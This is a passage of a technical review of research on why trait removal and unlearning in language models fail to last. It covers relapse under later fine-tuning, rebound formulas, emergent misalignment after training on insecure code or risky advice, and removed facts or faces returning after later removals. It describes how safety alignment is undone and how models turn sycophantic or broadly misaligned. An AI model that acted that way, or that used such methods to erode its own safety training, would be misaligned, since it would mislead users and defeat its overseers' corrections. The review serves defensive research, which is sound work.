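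The weight changes fit this account. The first 150 steps moved the weights within nearly the same space as the earlier training on the old questions, apparently undoing it, while later steps moved them in very different directions. Freezing the layers nearest the input during the new training raised accuracy on the task from 11% to 44%, compared with 22% for the best of the other methods that needed no stored data. Mixing some of the old data into the new training also restored performance.

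This means later training can undo a corrective update very quickly, and a small repair may then work just as quickly. A designer who controls the later stages could try freezing the same layers to protect the removal, though this may limit what the model can learn in those stages.

### The pull of earlier training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes a more general cause called elasticity, which has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original output distribution. Rebound means that the more deeply developers have aligned a model, the faster it returns to that distribution when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction.

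The argument treats a language model as a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the compression rate of a model with weights θ on a dataset D as

γ = H(D) / H_θ(D).

The ratio γ is H(D) divided by H_θ(D). H(D) is the entropy of the data, the smallest average number of bits that any code could use, and H_θ(D) is the average number needed with the model's predictions. If a text has an entropy of 2 bits per token and the model needs 2.5, then γ is 0.8. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment does, so the fit to the pretraining data dominates the model's overall fit. When further training disturbs the weights, the fit to the small alignment set should worsen most, and the outputs drift back towards those of the pretrained model. The effect resembles a spring, with a pull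 that grows as alignment moves the model further from its pretrained state.

According to the theory, larger models lose their good behaviour faster at first and more slowly later under harmful fine-tuning. If the same applies to removed traits, a removal that lasts on a small model organism may not last as long on a commercial model. The fixes found by Anthropic's agents are an obvious case to check.

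If elasticity holds, a trait from pretraining should tend to return, while one added by a short fine-tuning run should tend to fade. The experiments by He and colleagues with ordinary reasoning data fit this only in part. On GPT-OSS-20B, some of the cheating returned and harmful advice faded, and both changes moved the model back toward the original. But the Qwen3-4B checkpoint that still cheated heavily ended up cheating far less than the original model, so the reasoning data must have also discouraged cheating in some other way.

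Most model organisms acquire their trait in a short final stage of training. If models tend to revert to what they learned earlier, that tendency would help remove the trait, and the same method could do worse on a trait learned in pretraining.

### A formula for the rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound from the SFT gradient itself. Let S be the probability that the model gives a good response. In the simplest case, where a response is a single token and training on one token doesn't directly affect the scores of others, one step changes S by

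ΔS = η S(1 − S) [ (q⁺ − q⁻)·p − S Σ(q_i⁺)² + (1 − S) Σ(q_i⁻)² ],

leaving out terms of order η². Here η is the learning rate and p is the distribution of tokens in the training data. q⁺ is the model's distribution over tokens when its response is good, and q⁻ is the same for bad responses. The term with p is the driving force, which is positive when the training data resemble the model's good responses more than its bad ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force.

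The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's responses are. If the model spreads its good responses evenly over ten tokens, Σ(q_i⁺)² is 0.1, and if it always gives the same one, the sum is 1. For a model with S = 0.95 and both good and bad responses spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound force is −0.095 + 0.005 = −0.09. If its only good response is a stock refusal, the force is −0.95 + 0.005 = −0.945, about ten times as strong. Training data that resemble neither kind of response exert no driving force, so the rebound alone acts and S falls. At S = 0.05, with both kinds of response spread over ten tokens, the force is +0.09, so a badly behaved model is as unstable as a well-behaved one.

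This formula has no term for pretraining. If the training data are the model's own responses, the driving force exactly cancels the rebound. This suggests that a later update could help guard against the trait's return, with little extra effort, by including fresh samples of the model's own responses to prompts that test for the trait.

Under the formula, the claim that stronger alignment reverses faster also needs qualifying. When the two sums of squares are equal, the rebound force grows as S approaches 1, but the factor S(1 − S) shrinks, so S falls fastest in percentage points at about S = 0.79 and very slowly near S = 1. The claim holds for the log-odds, log(S/(1 − S)), because their rate of change is the rate for S divided by S(1 − S), which leaves only the force.

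For responses of many tokens, the result becomes

ΔS = η E[ Σ_m S_m(1 − S_m)(F_m^rebound + F_m^drive) ],

where S_m is the probability that the response will turn out good, given everything before position m. The two forces have the same form as before, except that a matrix now measures how much a step on one token in one context changes the model's scores in another. The expectation covers test prompts, the model's responses and the training examples. If the first few words settle whether a response will be good, S_m(1 − S_m) is close to zero from then on, and training can change S mainly through those words. This would help explain why safety training is often shallow.

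Huang and colleagues can't measure the forces in a full language model, so they tested whether models behave as the theory predicts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe responses and then on unsafe ones. To test the opposite direction, they trained models on data that cause broad misalignment and then on benign responses. They started from base models to avoid the effects of earlier safety training, and first trained them briefly on ordinary instructions. In both directions, the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour however long they had trained on the safe or misaligning data, so longer training gave no lasting protection. But the result doesn't clearly show the faster return that elasticity predicts for deeper alignment.

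The researchers then tested four sets of safe responses, ranging from one fixed template to a variety of styles. Models trained on narrower sets became unsafe faster, even when compared at the same safety rate, whether the second stage used harmful responses or ordinary instructions. Varied examples may teach a refusal that generalises better, so the result doesn't specifically confirm the rebound force. Either way, corrective examples should vary in wording and style.

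In a third stage, Huang and colleagues trained the models on the first stage's data again, beginning from checkpoints whose measured behaviour was closest to its original level. These models appeared to have lost what the first stage taught, but those with a longer first stage relearned it faster. This held for safety, misalignment, and positive and negative sentiment in film reviews. The researchers call this the rehearsal priming effect and attribute it to changes in q⁺ and q⁻ that remain after S has returned to its old value. A pull towards pretraining alone would not explain why checkpoints with nearly the same score relearned at different speeds.

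Given this effect, briefly repeating the removal data after each later update looks promising. The same effect could also quickly bring the trait back in models that once had it, since a few steps on bad data restored the full misalignment even after benign training had corrected it. The theory assumes SFT on a limited amount of data and a relatively stable interaction between examples, so it may not describe RL or a long production run.

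### Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that it is linked to internal features that represent personas, and that a toxic persona feature best predicts it. They also found that retraining on a small amount of good data restores good behaviour. Such an easy repair would be useful to a designer only if later training didn't bring the misalignment back just as easily.

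Rao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in two cycles. One used risky financial advice, then safe answers to the same questions, then the risky advice again. The other started and ended with the safe answers, with the risky advice in between. They used 6,000 pairs of safe and risky answers and tried both a minimal adapter and a larger one on all the target modules. At intervals, they sampled 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini score them from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

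Misalignment rose soon after training on the risky advice began, then fell sharply within 40 safe examples. When the researchers resumed training on the risky advice, the repaired model stayed aligned. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

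According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared when lengths were matched. The results section supports a narrower conclusion, that the repair no longer protected the model from a second round of bad data. It doesn't report how many length-matched examples the repair itself required, so the experiment is clearer evidence against lasting protection than against fast repair.

Length could have mattered in two ways. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long safe answers provide more training than 40 short risky ones. A model that has learned to write long answers may also get better scores if the judge prefers them. Matching the lengths changes both at once. To separate them, one could train on long risky answers and short safe ones, or have the judge score responses cut to the same length. One could also check whether length explains why rewritten answers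 worked better than human ones in Epifano's experiments.

Rao and colleagues used one model and one main dataset, so they can show that a difference in length can produce an apparently permanent repair, but not that it explains OpenAI's result or repairs of other models. Each measurement also came from only eight questions, so its 400 responses provide much less evidence than 400 independent responses would. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on other models, as in the length-matched cycles, neither state was permanent.

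Earlier work had found that the weights of a minimal adapter rotate suddenly at the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal warning sign and saw a similar spike at step 200 of the first phase, but not in later phases, and it didn't coincide with changes in behaviour. Designers can't yet use this signal to detect a relapse and still need to test the model's responses.

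### Comparing a relapse with an untreated model

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a retraining test on benign data with an untreated model as the control. The trait was a tendency to change a correct answer because of an unsupported hint, such as "I believe the answer is B".

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way whether or not the prompt contains the hint. The researchers compared four methods, which match the model's output text (BCT), internal activations (ACT), attention patterns (AttCT) or rate of choosing the hinted answer (RMCT). The first three compare versions of a prompt with and without the hint, and RMCT uses RL. After applying each method to Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers trained the models for 125 steps on 2,000 benign instruction examples.

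Let m₀ and m₁ be a treated model's rate of following wrong hints before and after the benign training, and u₀ and u₁ the untreated model's. The share of the improvement that the treated model lost is

(m₁ − m₀) / (u₀ − m₀),

and the share lost beyond the untreated model's own rise is

[(m₁ − m₀) − (u₁ − u₀)] / (u₀ − m₀).

The table gives averages over three runs for the treated models. A negative share means the treated model's rate rose by less than the untreated model's.

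| Model | Before benign training | After | Improvement lost | Lost beyond the untreated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untreated | 49.0% | 58.9% | – | – |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6% | 18.5% | 18.7% | −7.9% |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1% | 33.0% | 35.5% | −4.4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7% | 36.3% | 45.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1% | 19.9% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama, untreated | 55.5% | 69.9% | – | – |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0% | 49.2% | 66.6% | −7.1% |
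| Llama, ACT | 23.6% | 43.4% | 61.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4% | 42.7% | 54.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2% | 19.2% | 29.4% | 1.2% |

Once the change in the untreated models is subtracted, every Gemma result is within the variation between runs. The possible exception is ACT on Llama, which lost an extra 16.2% of its improvement. This extra loss appeared in all three runs, but its 95% interval is −2.1% to 34.6%. Without the subtraction, benign training would appear to have undone between a fifth and two thirds of the improvement.

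Subtraction assumes that benign training adds the same number of percentage points whatever a model's starting rate, which is debatable. With RMCT on Llama, the rate rose by 15 points, close to the untreated model's 14.4, but this was more than a fourfold increase from 4.2%. On the log-odds scale, the rate rose 2.8 times as much as the untreated model's, compared with 1.5 times for ACT. Percentage points are the better measure of how many more users will see the trait, but log-odds may be more informative for judging whether a nearly complete removal is being reversed.

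The improvement was sometimes less durable on kinds of hint absent from the training data. On Gemma, ACT and AttCT lost more than their entire initial gain on five such kinds, and about 40–50% of it even after subtraction. These percentages are unstable because the initial gains were small, but a relapse test should still include variants of the trait that the removal data left out.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the treated models still used the original mechanism, in which a few attention heads carry a hint's influence to the answer. Resetting those heads to the values they take without the hint corrected 60–91% of the errors that hints still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So a treated model that still uses a trait's mechanism does not necessarily relapse faster than an untreated model under benign training. Retraining on wrong hints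 would be a harsher test than benign training.

The benign data came from the same source as some of BCT's training data, which may have favoured BCT. The researchers also froze the adapter that contained each fix and trained a new one beside it. Later training that changes all the weights could have a different effect.

### Rehearsing the retraining during removal

If a removal tends to fail under retraining, the designer can simulate retraining during the removal. TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024) does this with meta-learning. It trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material, as an attacker would. It then computes the change that would make the copy worse at that material and applies this change to the original model.

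Sondej and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why this might work. Ordinary unlearning may leave an ability dormant in the weights, where the gradient no longer reaches it. Training the adversary would then reactivate the ability, so that unlearning can continue.

Their own method, MUDMAN, adds two steps to the meta-learning. It keeps a running average, a, of the gradient on ordinary text, and repeats the following loop:

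```
every n steps: adversary = copy of model

a = μ·a + (1 − μ)·gradient of ordinary-text loss at model
model = model − α_r·a

adversary = adversary − α_a·gradient of unwanted-text loss
u = gradient of the unlearning loss at adversary
u = u / length of u
set u to 0 for each weight where u and a differ in sign
model = model − α_u·u
```

The constants α_r, α_a and α_u are learning rates, and μ sets how slowly the running average changes. The unlearning loss falls as the adversary gets worse at the unwanted text. Dividing u by its length keeps removal from slowing as the gradients shrink.

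The sign check, called disruption masking, protects other abilities. If u is (0.6, −0.8) and a is (0.1, 0.2), the signs agree only for the first weight, so u becomes (0.6, 0). The remaining change should weaken the unwanted ability and, to leading order, improve prediction of ordinary text. MUDMAN filters out damaging changes beforehand, whereas other methods allow them and then try to repair the damage by training on ordinary text.

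Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on three models, with 14 million, 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. They tried to remove the ability to write Python code and, in a separate experiment, knowledge of hazardous biology. For each method, they tested hundreds of combinations of settings, and every trial ended with the same amount of relearning. They rejected trials that did too much damage to the model's other abilities. In the biology experiment, the limit was a loss of one percentage point on a general knowledge test with the biology and health questions removed.

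MUDMAN gave the most robust removal overall, and the researchers reported a 40% advantage over TAR. Disruption masking accounted for most of the difference. Leaving out meta-learning or the division by length also tended to make removal less robust, though not in every experiment. The comparison used a simplified TAR, without its initial stage of disrupting the model's internal representations, so it doesn't show how MUDMAN compares with the full two-stage method.

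Sondej and colleagues changed only the first layer of each feed-forward block, which worked better than changing other parts of the network. They suggest that this layer can switch neurons off, and that gradients can't easily switch an inactive neuron back on. If so, the removal may resist retraining partly because the ability is still there but hard for gradient descent to reach. An attacker who adds noise to the weights before retraining might then recover more of it. They used only SFT to try to bring the abilities back, and left unusual prompts and other attacks for future work. They also chose the settings that best resisted one fixed relearning stage, so a longer run or different data could restore more of the abilities.

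To use the method on a trait such as flattery, a designer would train the adversary on flattering replies and the running average on ordinary conversations. Keeping flattery out of those conversations is difficult but necessary, because the sign check would otherwise block the changes that weaken it. Factual knowledge is easier to separate than a habit that affects many kinds of reply. Sondej and colleagues also propose testing whether different unlearning methods work better when applied one after another, since their own experiments used a single method throughout.

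## How a later removal can bring back an earlier one

Removing one trait can also bring back another that was removed earlier, which is called reinstatement. If a designer trains away flattery and then harmful advice, the second update may partly undo the first, even if nobody trains the model on flattery again. The evidence below concerns facts, books, named people and images rather than behavioural traits, so the figures for flattery and harmful advice are invented.

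### Two removals that share weights

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y. The strength of its flattery is x, and the strength of its harmful advice is −0.6x + 0.8y. A strength of zero means the trait is gone. The weights start at x = 1 and y = 2, so both strengths start at 1. Each removal moves the weights the shortest distance that brings the trait it targets to zero.

| Step | x | y | Flattery | Harmful advice |
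|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove flattery | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Remove harmful advice | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Remove flattery again | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Remove harmful advice again | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0 |

Removing flattery lowers x, which makes harmful advice stronger. The shortest way to remove harmful advice is then to lower y and raise x, but raising x brings back nearly all of the flattery. If harmful advice is removed first, removing flattery brings harmful advice back to 0.96.

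Each trait has a direction in which it grows fastest, here (1, 0) for flattery and (−0.6, 0.8) for harmful advice. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and s the strength of the second trait when its removal begins. The second removal changes the first trait by −cs. Here c is −0.6 and s is 1.6, so the first trait increases by 0.96. If the directions are at right angles, c is zero and the second removal leaves the first trait unchanged. If c is positive, the second removal reduces the first trait further.

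A removed trait can return even when c is positive, because most removal updates also include ordinary data to protect the model's abilities. Suppose x = 1, y = 0.5, and the strength of some ability is 0.6x + 0.8y. Removing flattery sets x to 0, which cuts this ability from 1 to 0.4. If the ordinary data in the next update restore the ability to 1 by the shortest route, x rises to 0.36 and some flattery returns.

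A control run like the one in the earlier three-step example can detect this if its neutral data is the ordinary data from the second update.

### Facts cut one after another

Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested this on three small language models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters. The editing method, AI Engram, calculates a change to the weights directly, without any training. For a layer with weights W, it estimates the part that serves a given fact as

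W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†.

Σ⁺ is the covariance of the layer's inputs on sentences about the fact, Σ⁻ is the same for other sentences, and † marks a generalised inverse. The method then subtracts this part from the weights, at a strength of 0.6 in these experiments. Its inventors had suggested that the order of such cuts doesn't affect the final model. There is no ordinary training between cuts, so if a removed fact returns, the cuts themselves must have caused it. This makes the experiments an unusually clean test of reinstatement.

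The six facts were the locations of the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre, the Colosseum and the Brandenburg Gate, the link between insulin and the pancreas, and the creator of the Python programming language. Schessl used four sentences to calculate each cut and a fifth to test it. The measure was the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer,

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where x is the start of the test sentence and y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the answer. It is zero if the model is certain of the answer, and it rises as the answer becomes less likely. A higher NLL therefore means that the model knows the fact less well.

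Schessl removed knowledge of the Eiffel Tower, then the Colosseum, then insulin. In Qwen2-0.5B, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the Eiffel Tower rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after its own removal. It then fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum removal and 4.85 after the insulin removal, which indicates that some of the removed knowledge had returned. About nine tenths of that fall followed the removal of the Colosseum, another famous landmark, although Schessl calls both later removals unrelated.

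Converted from NLL, the average probability of each answer token (a geometric mean) was 95% at the start, 0.01% after the first cut and 0.8% at the end. The fact became about 58 times more likely than at its lowest point, but the model would still hardly ever have stated it. A designer who counted only correct answers would probably have missed this return.

The other two models give weaker support. In Qwen3-0.6B, the NLL of the Eiffel Tower fact rose at one point before falling from 13.20 to 9.88 after the insulin cut. In TinyLlama-1.1B it changed by only about 0.3, but that model gave the fact a low probability from the start (an NLL of 6.03).

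Schessl also compared two ways of making the same three cuts. The first calculated all three on the original model before applying any, while the second recalculated each cut after applying the previous one. The two final models differed by 61–71% of the total size of the edit. In Qwen3-0.6B, the NLL of the untouched Louvre fact was 2.82 with the first method and 6.93 with the second. Each cut changed the inputs to later layers, even for facts that Schessl never cut, and this drift grew with every cut in all three models. Measurements taken on the original model therefore become outdated as a sequence goes on.

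The order of the cuts mattered more for related facts. Cutting the facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in opposite orders produced models that differed by 81–100% of the size of the whole edit, compared with 47–68% for the Eiffel Tower and Python. In Qwen3-0.6B, the order of the two Paris cuts also affected the Colosseum fact, which Schessl had not cut. Its NLL was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other.

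This small study by one author used six facts, one test sentence for each, and one main sequence of three cuts. The calculations involve no randomness, so new seeds would not change the results, but other facts or wordings might. Schessl wrote down four predictions in advance, none of which was that an erased fact would return.

The clearest return occurred in Qwen2-0.5B, which also had the most collateral damage. Its edit was about 2.4 times as large, relative to its weights, as the edits to the other models. The first removal alone raised the Colosseum's NLL by 8.5, and the scores covered only the six facts, so it is hard to tell how well the model still worked. The result also doesn't fit the two-weight example, where if the first removal also weakens the second target, the second removal should push the first target further down. In Qwen2-0.5B, removing the Colosseum fact brought part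 of the Eiffel Tower fact back, so a designer can't rely on the first update's side effects to predict reinstatement.

### Longer sequences of removals

Two years earlier, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already found that removed text could return in language models. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, they removed ten books one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and six from Mistral-7B. They tested each model by giving it a passage from a book and comparing its continuation with the original text. Removed books could re-emerge at later steps with every unlearning algorithm they tested. Several algorithms also eventually destroyed much of the model's general ability, so a method that stopped books from re-emerging did not necessarily leave a useful model.

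In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed dozens of sets of training images from image classifiers, one after another. Old removals sometimes failed, and new ones became less effective. They call this plasticity collapse and attribute both problems to directions that many removals share.

In their simplified linear model, one step of removal t changes the weights to

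θ_t = (I + M_t^F − λM_t^R) θ_{t−1} − c_t.

The matrix M_t^F measures how strongly the images to forget depend on each direction in the weights, and M_t^R does the same for the images to keep. The constant λ sets how strongly to protect the kept images, and c_t depends on the labels. If M_t^F exceeds λM_t^R by at least ρ in a shared direction, every removal multiplies the existing weights in that direction by at least 1 + ρ. If ρ is 0.1, fifty removals multiply them by at least 117.

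A classifier can't keep working if its weights grow like this, so something must offset the growth. Later updates can either avoid the shared direction, which makes new removals weaker, or move back along it, which cancels part of the earlier removals. The researchers proved the growth mathematically, but their claim that training responds in these two ways is an interpretation, which they then checked in experiments.

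When each removal covered a random 1% of the training images, all five methods became less effective as the sequence went on. Accuracy on the last set to be forgotten was about 33.2% higher than when the researchers removed that set alone, though they don't say whether this means percentage points. When each removal covered a whole class of images, two methods based on random labels kept removing new classes, but the classifier began to recognise old ones again. With SalUn, one of the two methods, it recognised most of classes 35 to 60 again after successfully forgetting them. The maps showing this come from a single run.

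The updates themselves partly support the explanation. Around the removals that later failed, updates swung back and forth along the main shared direction. Where new removals weakened, a smaller share of each successive update lay along that direction. But the researchers calculated the direction from these same updates, and the largest updates influence it most. Since the early updates were larger, later ones would tend to match it less well even if the explanation were wrong.

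Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, counted how many forgotten faces came back over a longer sequence of deletions. They started with an image generator that could reproduce particular faces from its training data, and deleted up to 300 of them one at a time. They counted a face as forgotten if the similarity between the original and the model's reconstruction of it was below 0.7. The table shows the share of forgotten faces that were back at the end, averaged over three runs. LASTING is the researchers' own method.

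| Method | 50 deletions | 100 deletions | 200 deletions | 300 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 3.3% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| FU | 0.7% | 3.3% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 26.2% | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 24.7% | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| LASTING | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

ReTrack and SISS were almost equal after 100 deletions, but after 300, about half of the faces ReTrack had removed had returned, so a test that stopped at 100 would have been misleading. With 200 deletions under SISS, the share that returned was 5.5%, 20.5% or 14.5%, depending on which set of faces the researchers deleted.

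Checking only the final model also misses some returns. In one run of 300 deletions with SISS, 70 of 298 forgotten faces came back at some point, and 41 of those were gone again by the end. A model released partway through the sequence could have reproduced some of those faces.

More training per deletion caused more of the forgotten faces to return. When Kim and colleagues gave SISS about as much computation as LASTING, the average similarity immediately after each deletion fell from 0.28 to 0.07, so the deletions looked more thorough. Yet 31.0% of the forgotten faces were back at the end, compared with 9.7% for ordinary SISS, probably because longer updates move the weights further and disturb more of the earlier deletions. This comparison comes from a single run, but it is a reason to stop a removal once the trait's rate is low enough.

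SISS also trains on images the model should keep during every deletion, and this ordinary training may have caused some of these returns. The evidence is therefore less clean than Schessl's, although it covers far more removals.

### A test that found no return

In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) removed knowledge of ten famous people from a language model in two stages of five. Their method finds a direction in the model's internal activations that marks a person and weakens the activations along it. It then trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the resulting behaviour.

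| Group | Names mentioned at the start | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five people | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Second five people | 80% | 57% | 0% |

None of the first five people returned after the second removal, which seems to have strengthened the first removal. The probability of words associated with these people, measured over the first ten steps of each response, fell from 0.005% after stage 1 to 0.0002% after stage 2.

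One explanation is that both removals pushed the model in the same direction. Stage 1 had already made the model less likely to mention the second five people, which corresponds to a positive c in the two-weight example. The researchers also found that their method could suppress musicians they hadn't tried to remove. A removal that spreads to similar people may protect earlier removals, but it also takes away knowledge the model should keep.

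The adapters may matter too. In stage 2, the researchers loaded a new adapter trained on the second group, and it is unclear whether they kept the first one loaded. If they did, the second stage could not overwrite the first adapter's weights, although the two adapters could still counteract each other. If they removed it, the second adapter suppressed the first group by itself, which would show how broadly that adapter worked but not whether the first removal survived.

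The test was also very short, with at most one update after each group's removal, compared with two after Schessl's first cut and up to 299 after Kim and colleagues' first deletion. The mention rates for each person are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six prompts per person. Zero mentions in 30 responses would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, even if the responses were independent.

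The figures also conflict. The results table puts mentions of the second group at 57% before stage 2, but the appendix describes them as near zero. If the appendix is right, stage 2 had little left to remove and was less likely to disturb the first removal. The experiment shows that reinstatement doesn't always happen, but not that this method prevents it.

### Countermeasures and their costs

**Repeating earlier removal data** is the most direct remedy. In the two-weight example, flattery returned to 0.96 after the first round of removals and to 0.35 after the second, and each further round would leave 36% of the flattery that remained after the previous one. But each repeated removal also brings back some of the other trait, so it's better to mix a little of the old data into the new update than to keep alternating between the two removals.

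The amount of training depends on how much of each earlier removal the designer repeats. With ten removals, repeating every earlier one in full after each new one takes 55 updates' worth of training instead of ten. Repeating each at a tenth of its length takes 14.5. The designer must also keep the data from earlier removals, which is usually possible for a trait but could defeat the purpose when someone has asked a company to delete personal information.

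**Keeping updates from overlapping** means removing the part of each new update that lies along an earlier one. If u is the new update and a is the direction of the old one, scaled to length 1, the designer applies

u − (u · a) a.

In the two-weight example, the second removal would then change only y, from 2 to 0, and flattery would stay at zero. The weights would move by 2 instead of 1.6, and a longer move can do more damage to other abilities. In general, the required distance grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 when c is −0.6 and 3.2 when c is −0.95.

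Each direction a designer protects also leaves less room for later updates. Shi and colleagues blame the weakening of new removals on avoiding a shared direction, so strict protection could keep earlier removals from being undone but make later ones weaker. Schessl's measurements suggest that the stored directions also go out of date as the model changes. The FG-OrIU method already uses this kind of separation for image models, but Shi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it doesn't work with the kinds of network they used.

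A variant that needs less computation would adapt the sign check from MUDMAN, the unlearning method of Sondej and colleagues. At each step, the designer would calculate a gradient on the earlier removal examples and drop any weight change that would make those examples less likely. The check adjusts to the current model, but it requires keeping the earlier examples and calculating an extra gradient at every step.

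**Removing all the targets together** avoids the problem in the simple example, because a single update can bring both strengths to zero. The search by Anthropic's agents for updates that improved ten traits at once suggests this can work on real models. However, the designer must know all the targets in advance. If a new one appears later, the designer has to return to the original checkpoint and retrain on the full set, losing any other improvements made since. If ten targets arrive one at a time, this again takes about 55 updates' worth of training.

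Schessl's comparison of cuts calculated once and cuts recalculated each time doesn't settle whether joint removal helps. Calculating the cuts once damaged the Louvre fact less, but Schessl reports the Eiffel Tower's return only for the recalculated cuts.

**Making each removal broader** is the approach behind LASTING. At every training step, it searches for a slightly altered version of the target image that the model can still reconstruct easily, and removes that version instead. The search helps because a face can look forgotten while close variants of it remain easy to reconstruct. Kim and colleagues measured this weakness as

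(L_target − L_variant) / L_target,

where L_target is the model's reconstruction loss on the deleted image and L_variant is the loss on the easiest variant found nearby. If one randomly chosen face later returned and another didn't, the one that returned had the higher score 67–75% of the time, depending on the method. The score could therefore help a tester decide which removals to watch, though it makes too many mistakes to replace retesting.

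LASTING needs 960 seconds per deletion, compared with 258 for SISS, on which it builds. The extra time seems to provide a specific benefit, because removing randomly altered images made returns more common than with ordinary SISS (23.7% against 5.5% over 200 deletions). LASTING's advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. After 30 deletions, 5.9% of forgotten images had returned, compared with 6.9% for ReTrack, which left more images forgotten overall.

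**Retesting every earlier removal** takes little compute compared with training. Ten removals require 55 trait measurements if the designer tests the current target and all earlier ones after each update. At 299 responses per measurement, enough to rule out a rate above 1% if none shows the trait, this comes to about 16,400 responses. Retesting can't prevent a trait from returning, but it should be part of any sequence, even one that uses another countermeasure.

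### From facts and images to traits

The mechanism should carry over to behavioural traits, since it requires only that two updates change some of the same weights or activations. The rates at which deleted faces returned probably won't apply to traits. Kim and colleagues made up to 300 deletions, while a developer may want to remove only three or four traits. Under SISS, about 2% of faces had returned after 50 deletions, so a short sequence of similar updates might cause no noticeable return. But an update against a trait may run for much longer than the deletion of one face, and longer deletions made returns more common.

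Traits also affect many more kinds of response than a fact about the Eiffel Tower does, so two trait removals have more opportunity to interfere with each other. They may also help each other, as the two removals of famous people seem to have done. For instance, an update that teaches a model to admit uncertainty might also make it less likely to flatter users. Experiments on traits are needed to show whether changing one behaviour strengthens or weakens another.

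Deleting a fact or a face leaves the model without a particular answer, while training against flattery usually teaches it a better response, such as candid criticism. Later updates may include many candid answers, which would reinforce the removal without deliberate repetition, or they may reward agreeable answers, which would weaken it.

A direct test of reinstatement would apply the three fixes that Anthropic's agents developed on Qwen3.5-2B in all six ordered pairs, and compare each pair with a control trained on only the ordinary data from the second fix. This would take 15 half-hour training runs per seed, or roughly 23 GPU-hours for three random seeds.

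## How changing one trait brings out another

An update can bring out a bad trait that the model has never visibly shown. Unlike in reinstatement, the designer has no past measurement to indicate what to look for. The cause is a coupling between two behaviours, meaning that training on one also changes the other. The evidence below concerns behaviours, but the clearest experiments add a behaviour rather than remove one.

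### Warmth and insecure code

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) rewrote the model responses in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on them with SFT. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives 10 to 30 points. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Around seven of those points would probably have appeared without the stated belief, so the rise in sycophancy is closer to four.

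As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates changed by between −13 and +3 points, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the rise in errors after warmth training. Warm replies were also shorter, but the rise was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Epifano saw a similar gap after training models on medical advice. All the models scored within one point of the original on medical benchmarks, but the judged quality of their written answers varied by more than fifty points.

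More surprisingly, training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o learned from 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws. It then gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class.

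The models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests usually did so, without becoming broadly misaligned. A designer who measures only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

### Couplings learned from documents

These experiments reveal couplings but not where they come from. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created some on purpose. They invented three characters with two behaviours each:

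| Character | Behaviour they trained later | Behaviour they only measured |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum research | Wants to conquer humanity |
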